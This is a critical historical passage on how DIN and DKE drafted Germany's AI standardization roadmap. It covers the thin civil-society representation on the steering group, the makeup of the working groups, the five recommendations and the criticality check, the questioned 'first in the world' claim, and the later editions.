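DIN wrote in its announcement of the steering group that "representatives of civil society" had helped to found the group, and it repeated the claim in October. The trade press also repeated it, with Rusch (2019) writing in *Artificial intelligence is getting its own DIN standard* on the Hannover Messe website that the members came from business, politics, academia and society.

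The membership lists offer little support for this. Neither includes a consumer organisation or a trade union. The only plausible candidate is Stefan Heumann of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a non-profit think tank on technology and society. He qualifies if civil society means everything outside the state, business and universities. But a think tank has no members whose interests it must defend, and this one was funded by foundations, public money and company donations. DIN used the plural, but even this broad definition covers only one of the 18 members. Wahlster left the category out in 2021, when he described the group as "18 Members from Industry, Academia, and Government".

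In DIN's defence, the steering group was not a standards committee, so the rules that protect stakeholder groups in such committees did not apply to it. DIN had also invited civil society to join the working groups. But the steering group set the direction for those groups, and DIN could easily have found suitable people for it, since its own AI committee already included experts from consumer protection and occupational safety.

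Beining's paper is awkward for DIN here too, because it came from Heumann's own think tank and she thanked him for help with its conception. It appeared in October 2020, a month before the roadmap. Beining wrote about standards work in general and did not discuss the steering group. She found that researchers and civil society struggle to take part effectively, since doing so requires technical expertise, money, timely notice of the work and knowledge of how the institutions operate. Industry can usually meet these conditions, so participants tend to be those with strong economic interests. She thought this more serious for AI than for other products because AI can affect people's chances in areas such as health and employment, and she considered broad participation a precondition for any attempt to promote "ethical AI" through standards.

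The roadmap contains something like an answer to Beining, although DIN and DKE addressed it to small firms and did not mention Beining. They wrote that the larger party does not decide in standards work, because decisions require consensus. That requirement protects those who take part, but Beining's concern was about who gets to take part.

The membership changed in May 2021, when the economics, labour and research ministries set up a coordination group to replace the steering group. It had a clearer basis than its predecessor, since the three ministries, acting for the federal government, formally instructed it to carry out everything needed to implement the roadmap. Elmas's slides show a separate category for "society and ethics" with three members:

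- Jutta Gurkmann of the consumer federation vzbv
- Detlef Gerst of the metalworkers' union IG Metall
- Julia Kloiber of Superrr Lab, a non-profit organisation that works on technology and society

Heumann was no longer a member. Elmas listed 17 people and one vacancy, while eco's *Inaugural Meeting of the German AI Standardisation and Conformity Coordination Group* (2021) gives a total of 21. The three therefore held a sixth or a seventh of the seats, depending on which count is right.

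The ministries may have been responding to criticism or preparing for the EU's AI law, which the European Commission had proposed a few weeks earlier. They found a consumer advocate and a trade unionist willing to serve, so leaving both out in 2019 was a choice or an oversight. The group also came to rely less on individual companies. DIN later listed IBM's Hildesheim as the member for Bitkom and Bosch's Christoph Peylo as the member for the engineering and car industry associations. It still listed Wahlster for Plattform Lernende Systeme, alongside a separate member for DFKI, but no longer listed the consumer federation.

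## Drafting the roadmap, October 2019 to November 2020

### The opening event

About 300 people came to BMWi in Berlin on 16 October 2019 for the official start of the roadmap. Ulrich Nussbaum, a state secretary at the ministry, said that Germany needed reliable standards to advance "AI made in Germany". After talks and discussions, the participants split into seven workshops on subjects DIN and DKE had chosen: basic topics, ethics, IT security, quality and certification, mobility and logistics, industrial automation, and medicine.

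The working groups that followed had the same seven topics, so the organisers had settled the structure before most of the experts met. DIN and DKE later explained that industry, mobility and medicine were particularly important for Germany. Their chart of the subject shows five more fields of application that had no working group: sustainability, finance and services, agriculture, construction, and retail. It also lists the legal framework, which had no working group either, as a topic common to all fields.

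Finance is the most serious omission, because a finance group could have filled the gap the ethics project left on lending. When DIN asked experts in early 2021 which fields to add, the answers Elmas presented included financial services, insurance and the public sector.

### The working groups and their members

The groups started work in January 2020, and their heads led the drafting.

| Working group | Heads |
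|---|---|
| Basic topics | Peter Deussen (Microsoft), Wolfgang Hildesheim (IBM) |
| Ethics/Responsible AI | Tobias Krafft (Technical University of Kaiserslautern) |
| Quality, conformity assessment and certification | Maximilian Poretschkin (Fraunhofer IAIS), Daniel Loevenich (BSI) |
| IT security in AI systems | Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug (secunet) |
| Industrial automation | Christoph Legat (HEKUMA) |
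| Mobility and logistics | Reinhard Stolle, Bogdan Bereczki (both Argo AI) |
| AI in medicine | Johann Wilhelm Weidringer (Bavarian State Chamber of Physicians and German Medical Association) |

Six of the ten heads came from companies, and four of those six worked for American firms or their German subsidiaries. This is a little awkward for a project meant to strengthen Germany against competitors such as the USA. The likely reason is that large international firms can spare experts for months of unpaid work.

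DIN and DKE also published a pie chart of the groups' membership. If the shares are in the same order as the chart's legend, the breakdown for 300 people is as follows.

| Kind of organisation | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 28% | 84 |
| Research institutes | 17% | 51 |
| Universities and colleges | 15% | 45 |
| Small and medium-sized firms | 14% | 42 |
| Associations | 12% | 36 |
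| Public sector and federal agencies | 8% | 24 |
| Trade unions and employers' liability insurance associations | 5% | 15 |
| Foundations, societies and non-profits | 1% | 3 |

Companies thus supplied about 126 people and research about 96. Small firms held a third of the company places, a larger share than in the steering group. The number of trade unionists cannot be worked out because the chart combines them with the associations that insure employers against workplace accidents. Consumer organisations have no category of their own, so any that took part were probably counted as associations, alongside the business lobbies.

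The figure of 300 is a generous rounding. In the roadmap's foreword, Wahlster and Winterhalter thanked 185 authors and 88 other participants, a total of 273. Adding the steering group and its guests would bring the total to just under 300, though DIN may not have counted this way. Elmas rounded the number of authors down to 180. The 300 guests at the opening event were counted separately, and nobody has published how many of them later joined a group.

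DIN's press release, *AI* (2020), gave the roadmap's length as 200 pages, while Elmas gave 236. Her figure is more plausible because the last section listed in the contents of the English edition starts on page 213.

### Seven months of drafting

DIN described the roadmap as the result of about a year of concentrated work, counting from the opening event. Drafting took seven months. According to Elmas, the groups finished the manuscript in July 2020 after more than 60 meetings, or roughly nine per group. Editing followed, and the roadmap was published in November. Her timeline shows no period for public comment on the manuscript, although the much smaller ethics project had included one.

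The coronavirus pandemic reached Germany while the groups were drafting, but there is no sign that it delayed the roadmap. Neither Elmas's timeline nor DIN's press release mentions any effect on the work. The Digital Summit was held online but still took place in the autumn, as DIN and DKE had announced in October 2019. The experts shared their texts on DIN.ONE, DIN's online platform, which presumably made it easier to carry on without meeting in person.

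The pandemic did affect the roadmap's content in one place. In discussing how to weigh values against one another, the ethics group used the debate over lifting quarantine rules as its example. The group wrote that human life is supposed to be the highest good, yet people in many countries were weighing it against economic damage. It concluded that no set of values stays free of economic considerations in practice.

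Seven groups appear to have written the chapters separately. DIN and DKE wanted the roadmap to raise European values to the international level, but the group on basic topics warned that World Trade Organization principles bar ISO and IEC from using a standard to spread values that lack international recognition. The summary and recommendations do not address this serious objection to one of the roadmap's main aims.

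The basic topics chapter also presents two models of how to develop an AI system, one from a DIN specification and one from VDE and DKE. The group postponed the choice between them. It also decided not to define artificial intelligence and printed five existing definitions instead. That was reasonable while ISO and IEC were still working on their own terminology, but it left readers without a clear statement of what counts as AI.

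The steering group met six times in 2020. It adopted the final recommendations by consensus in a closed meeting with the heads of the working groups. At most 29 people could take part in that decision, since Hildesheim was both a steering group member and a working group head. Most of the approximately 300 experts could influence the five recommendations only through their group's chapter and its head, so DIN's *First edition of the German Standardization Roadmap Artificial Intelligence* overstates their role when it credits the recommendations to them.

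### More than 70 needs and five recommendations

The working groups identified more than 70 needs for standards. The basic topics group listed six and the ethics group eight. Some involved German support for ISO and IEC projects already under way, on subjects such as risk management and data quality. Others were closer to research programmes. The ethics group, for example, wanted standards to help machines take account of ethical principles through an ontology, a formal description of concepts and how they relate.

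The needs also partly covered fairness, which the ethics project had left out. The basic topics group called for technical and organisational measures against discrimination. The ethics group set out five tests for a fair decision procedure: consistency, neutrality, accuracy, the ability to reverse a wrong decision, and representative data for different groups of people.

From the chapters, the steering group and the heads drew five main recommendations:

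1. Germany should develop standard data models so that AI systems from different companies can exchange data.
2. A basic security standard should bring together existing IT security standards and add what is specific to AI.
3. Developers should have a quick initial check of whether an AI system can cause ethical conflicts at all.
4. A national programme called "Trusted AI" should develop reliable tests as a basis for certification.
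5. Standards bodies should work out what is needed from practical uses of AI and test draft specifications on them.

### The initial criticality check

The third recommendation can be traced back to the ethics group, and in part to its head. Krafft had developed a scheme with his colleague Katharina Zweig for deciding how strictly to regulate automated decision-making systems. It places each system in one of five classes according to two questions:

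- How much harm could the system do to people's rights, their lives or society as a whole?
- How far do people depend on its decision?

The second answer depends on whether a human reviews the result, whether people can switch to another system, and whether they can challenge a decision. An online shop's recommendations score low because the customer still chooses what to buy. The ethics group preferred this scheme to the European Commission's proposal of early 2020, which distinguished only between high risk and everything else.

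The basic topics group used a similar scale, based on potential harm, from the government's Data Ethics Commission. DIN and DKE treated the scale as a visual presentation of Krafft and Zweig's scheme, but the two chapters attach different requirements to the levels.

| Level | Basic topics group | Ethics group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special measures, e.g. for shopping recommendations | No duties, but an investigation if harm is suspected |
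| 2 | Disclosure and checks of misconduct, e.g. for dynamic pricing | Access for testing inputs and outputs |
| 3 | Approval procedures as well, e.g. for automatic credit decisions | Full description of input data and verifiable quality |
| 4 | Published algorithms and continuous supervision as well, e.g. for medical diagnosis and automated driving | Only systems whose every decision is traceable |
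| 5 | Complete or partial ban, e.g. on autonomous weapons | Ban |

The difference matters most at level 4. The ethics group acknowledged that its requirement would generally rule out many learning methods, including neural networks. But the other group's examples for this level, medical diagnosis and automated driving, rely heavily on neural networks to recognise images. Together, the two chapters would bar much of the technology that the medicine and mobility groups were meant to help bring into use.

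The initial check was supposed to come before any of this, and the ethics group listed it as its first need. The group cited research suggesting that only a small percentage of the automated decision-making systems used in Germany could cause personal or social harm. A short check would let the other systems proceed without further requirements and counter the complaint that ethics means red tape.

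The steering group and the heads adopted the text of that need almost word for word as the third recommendation, adding a closing sentence that recommended designing such a check. For details, however, a footnote refers to the basic topics chapter and its scale, without mentioning the ethics group's reasoning. The closed meeting evidently did not settle which version should apply.

Nobody had yet designed the check. Deciding where "uncritical" ends is the hard part, and neither chapter includes a procedure for it. Under the recommendation, the check must also clarify "quickly and legally" whether a system has to meet transparency requirements. A voluntary standard cannot do this on its own, because only a law can impose or lift a developer's legal duties.

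### The result and the government's commission

DIN, DKE and BMWi presented the roadmap on 30 November 2020 and handed it to the federal government. In the foreword, Wahlster and Winterhalter wrote that the roadmap had implemented one of the strategy's twelve fields of action, but Peter Altmaier, the economics minister, called it "a first step" in his greeting. Altmaier was right, because that field, number 10, also included a European initiative and several other measures.

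The survey of standards most clearly fulfils the commission. DIN and DKE devoted a chapter of about 20 pages to published AI standards, other standards relevant to AI, current projects and the responsible committees. Wahlster and Winterhalter wrote that it covered everything published on AI up to then. This was achievable because so few AI standards existed.

The government had also wanted the roadmap to require a check of whether existing standards were "AI-compatible". DIN and DKE only suggested such a review and gave it less than a page. In May 2021, Elmas still listed the review among the tasks for the new coordination group.

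Machine-readable standards received far more attention than the compatibility review, with about six pages in the main text and a separate annex. The foreword also described future standards that software could interpret and verify for itself. Yet neither subject was among the five main recommendations, although the government had asked for both in 2018. The final list followed the working groups' own priorities more closely than it followed the government's strategy.

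Wahlster had promised to order the needs by urgency, but that had to wait for the workshops of early 2021, for which about 500 people registered. DIN also assessed how mature each need was, because some were still too vague for a committee to act on. A ranking in the roadmap itself would have been more useful to the ministries, which had to decide what to fund.

### Was Germany first?

Wahlster and Winterhalter began the foreword with the claim that Germany was "the first country in the world" to present a comprehensive analysis of existing and missing international standards for AI. At least three countries had already published something similar:

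- In January 2018 the China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state research body, issued a white paper on AI standards with a framework for future work and a list of individual standards.
- In August 2019 the US standards agency NIST published a plan for the federal government's part in AI standards, which reviewed the state of the work and named nine areas of focus.
- In March 2020 Standards Australia, the country's national standards body, published its own AI standards roadmap.

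The claim therefore depends on the word "comprehensive", and "one of the first" would have been accurate. The American and Australian documents dealt largely with how their countries should take part in standards work, and the German roadmap went into more detail on particular industries. The Chinese white paper is harder to exclude as less comprehensive, because it also surveyed existing standards and set out what should follow. In their introduction, DIN and DKE described the AI strategies of China and the USA but did not mention either country's standards document.

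### After the first edition

The government updated its AI Strategy in December 2020, days after the handover. According to Elmas, the new priorities were fighting the pandemic, sustainability, environmental and climate protection, and international networking. In March 2021 a research project called "Zertifizierte KI" (certified AI) began developing test methods ready for standardization. It had a total budget of about €10.8 million and was due to run until February 2026. The project was close to what the fourth recommendation had called for, but smaller than the national programme it proposed.

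DIN and DKE published a second edition in December 2022, again with Wahlster and Winterhalter as publishers. The economics ministry had commissioned this one too, according to CEN-CENELEC's *DIN and DKE published the second edition of the German Standardization Roadmap*. More than 570 experts worked on this larger project, which made six main recommendations and identified 122 needs for action, nine of them for lawmakers, according to the December version of DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe* (2024). No third edition appears to be public.

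By then the EU was preparing its AI law, which changed the purpose of the work. DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der ersten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) lists starting standards projects and recruiting AI experts among the goals of the first edition. For the second edition, DIN added the goal of helping to implement the AI Act. The law also covered much of what DIN and DKE had intended the criticality check to do. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 already sorted AI uses into banned, high-risk, low-risk and unregulated.

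Some of the standardization needs identified in 2020 have since led to standards. The basic topics group had put an international standard for AI management systems at the top of its list, and ISO and IEC published one in 2023 as ISO/IEC 42001. A German draft, DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2025), followed in September 2025. The AI risk management standard, which the group had also listed as a need, has been a German standard since July 2025, according to DIN Media's *Information technology* (2025).

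These two are weak evidence of the roadmap's influence, because in 2020 ISO and IEC were already working on the risk management project and voting on whether to start the other. A better candidate is DIN/TS 92004, a German specification for identifying risks in AI systems. DIN listed it among the documents that take up the roadmap's needs in the April 2024 version of *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe*.

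The European standards meant to support the AI Act have proved harder to agree on. DIN wrote in the *NIA Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of its IT standards committee, that experts were still struggling to reach consensus and could not meet the European Commission's deadline.
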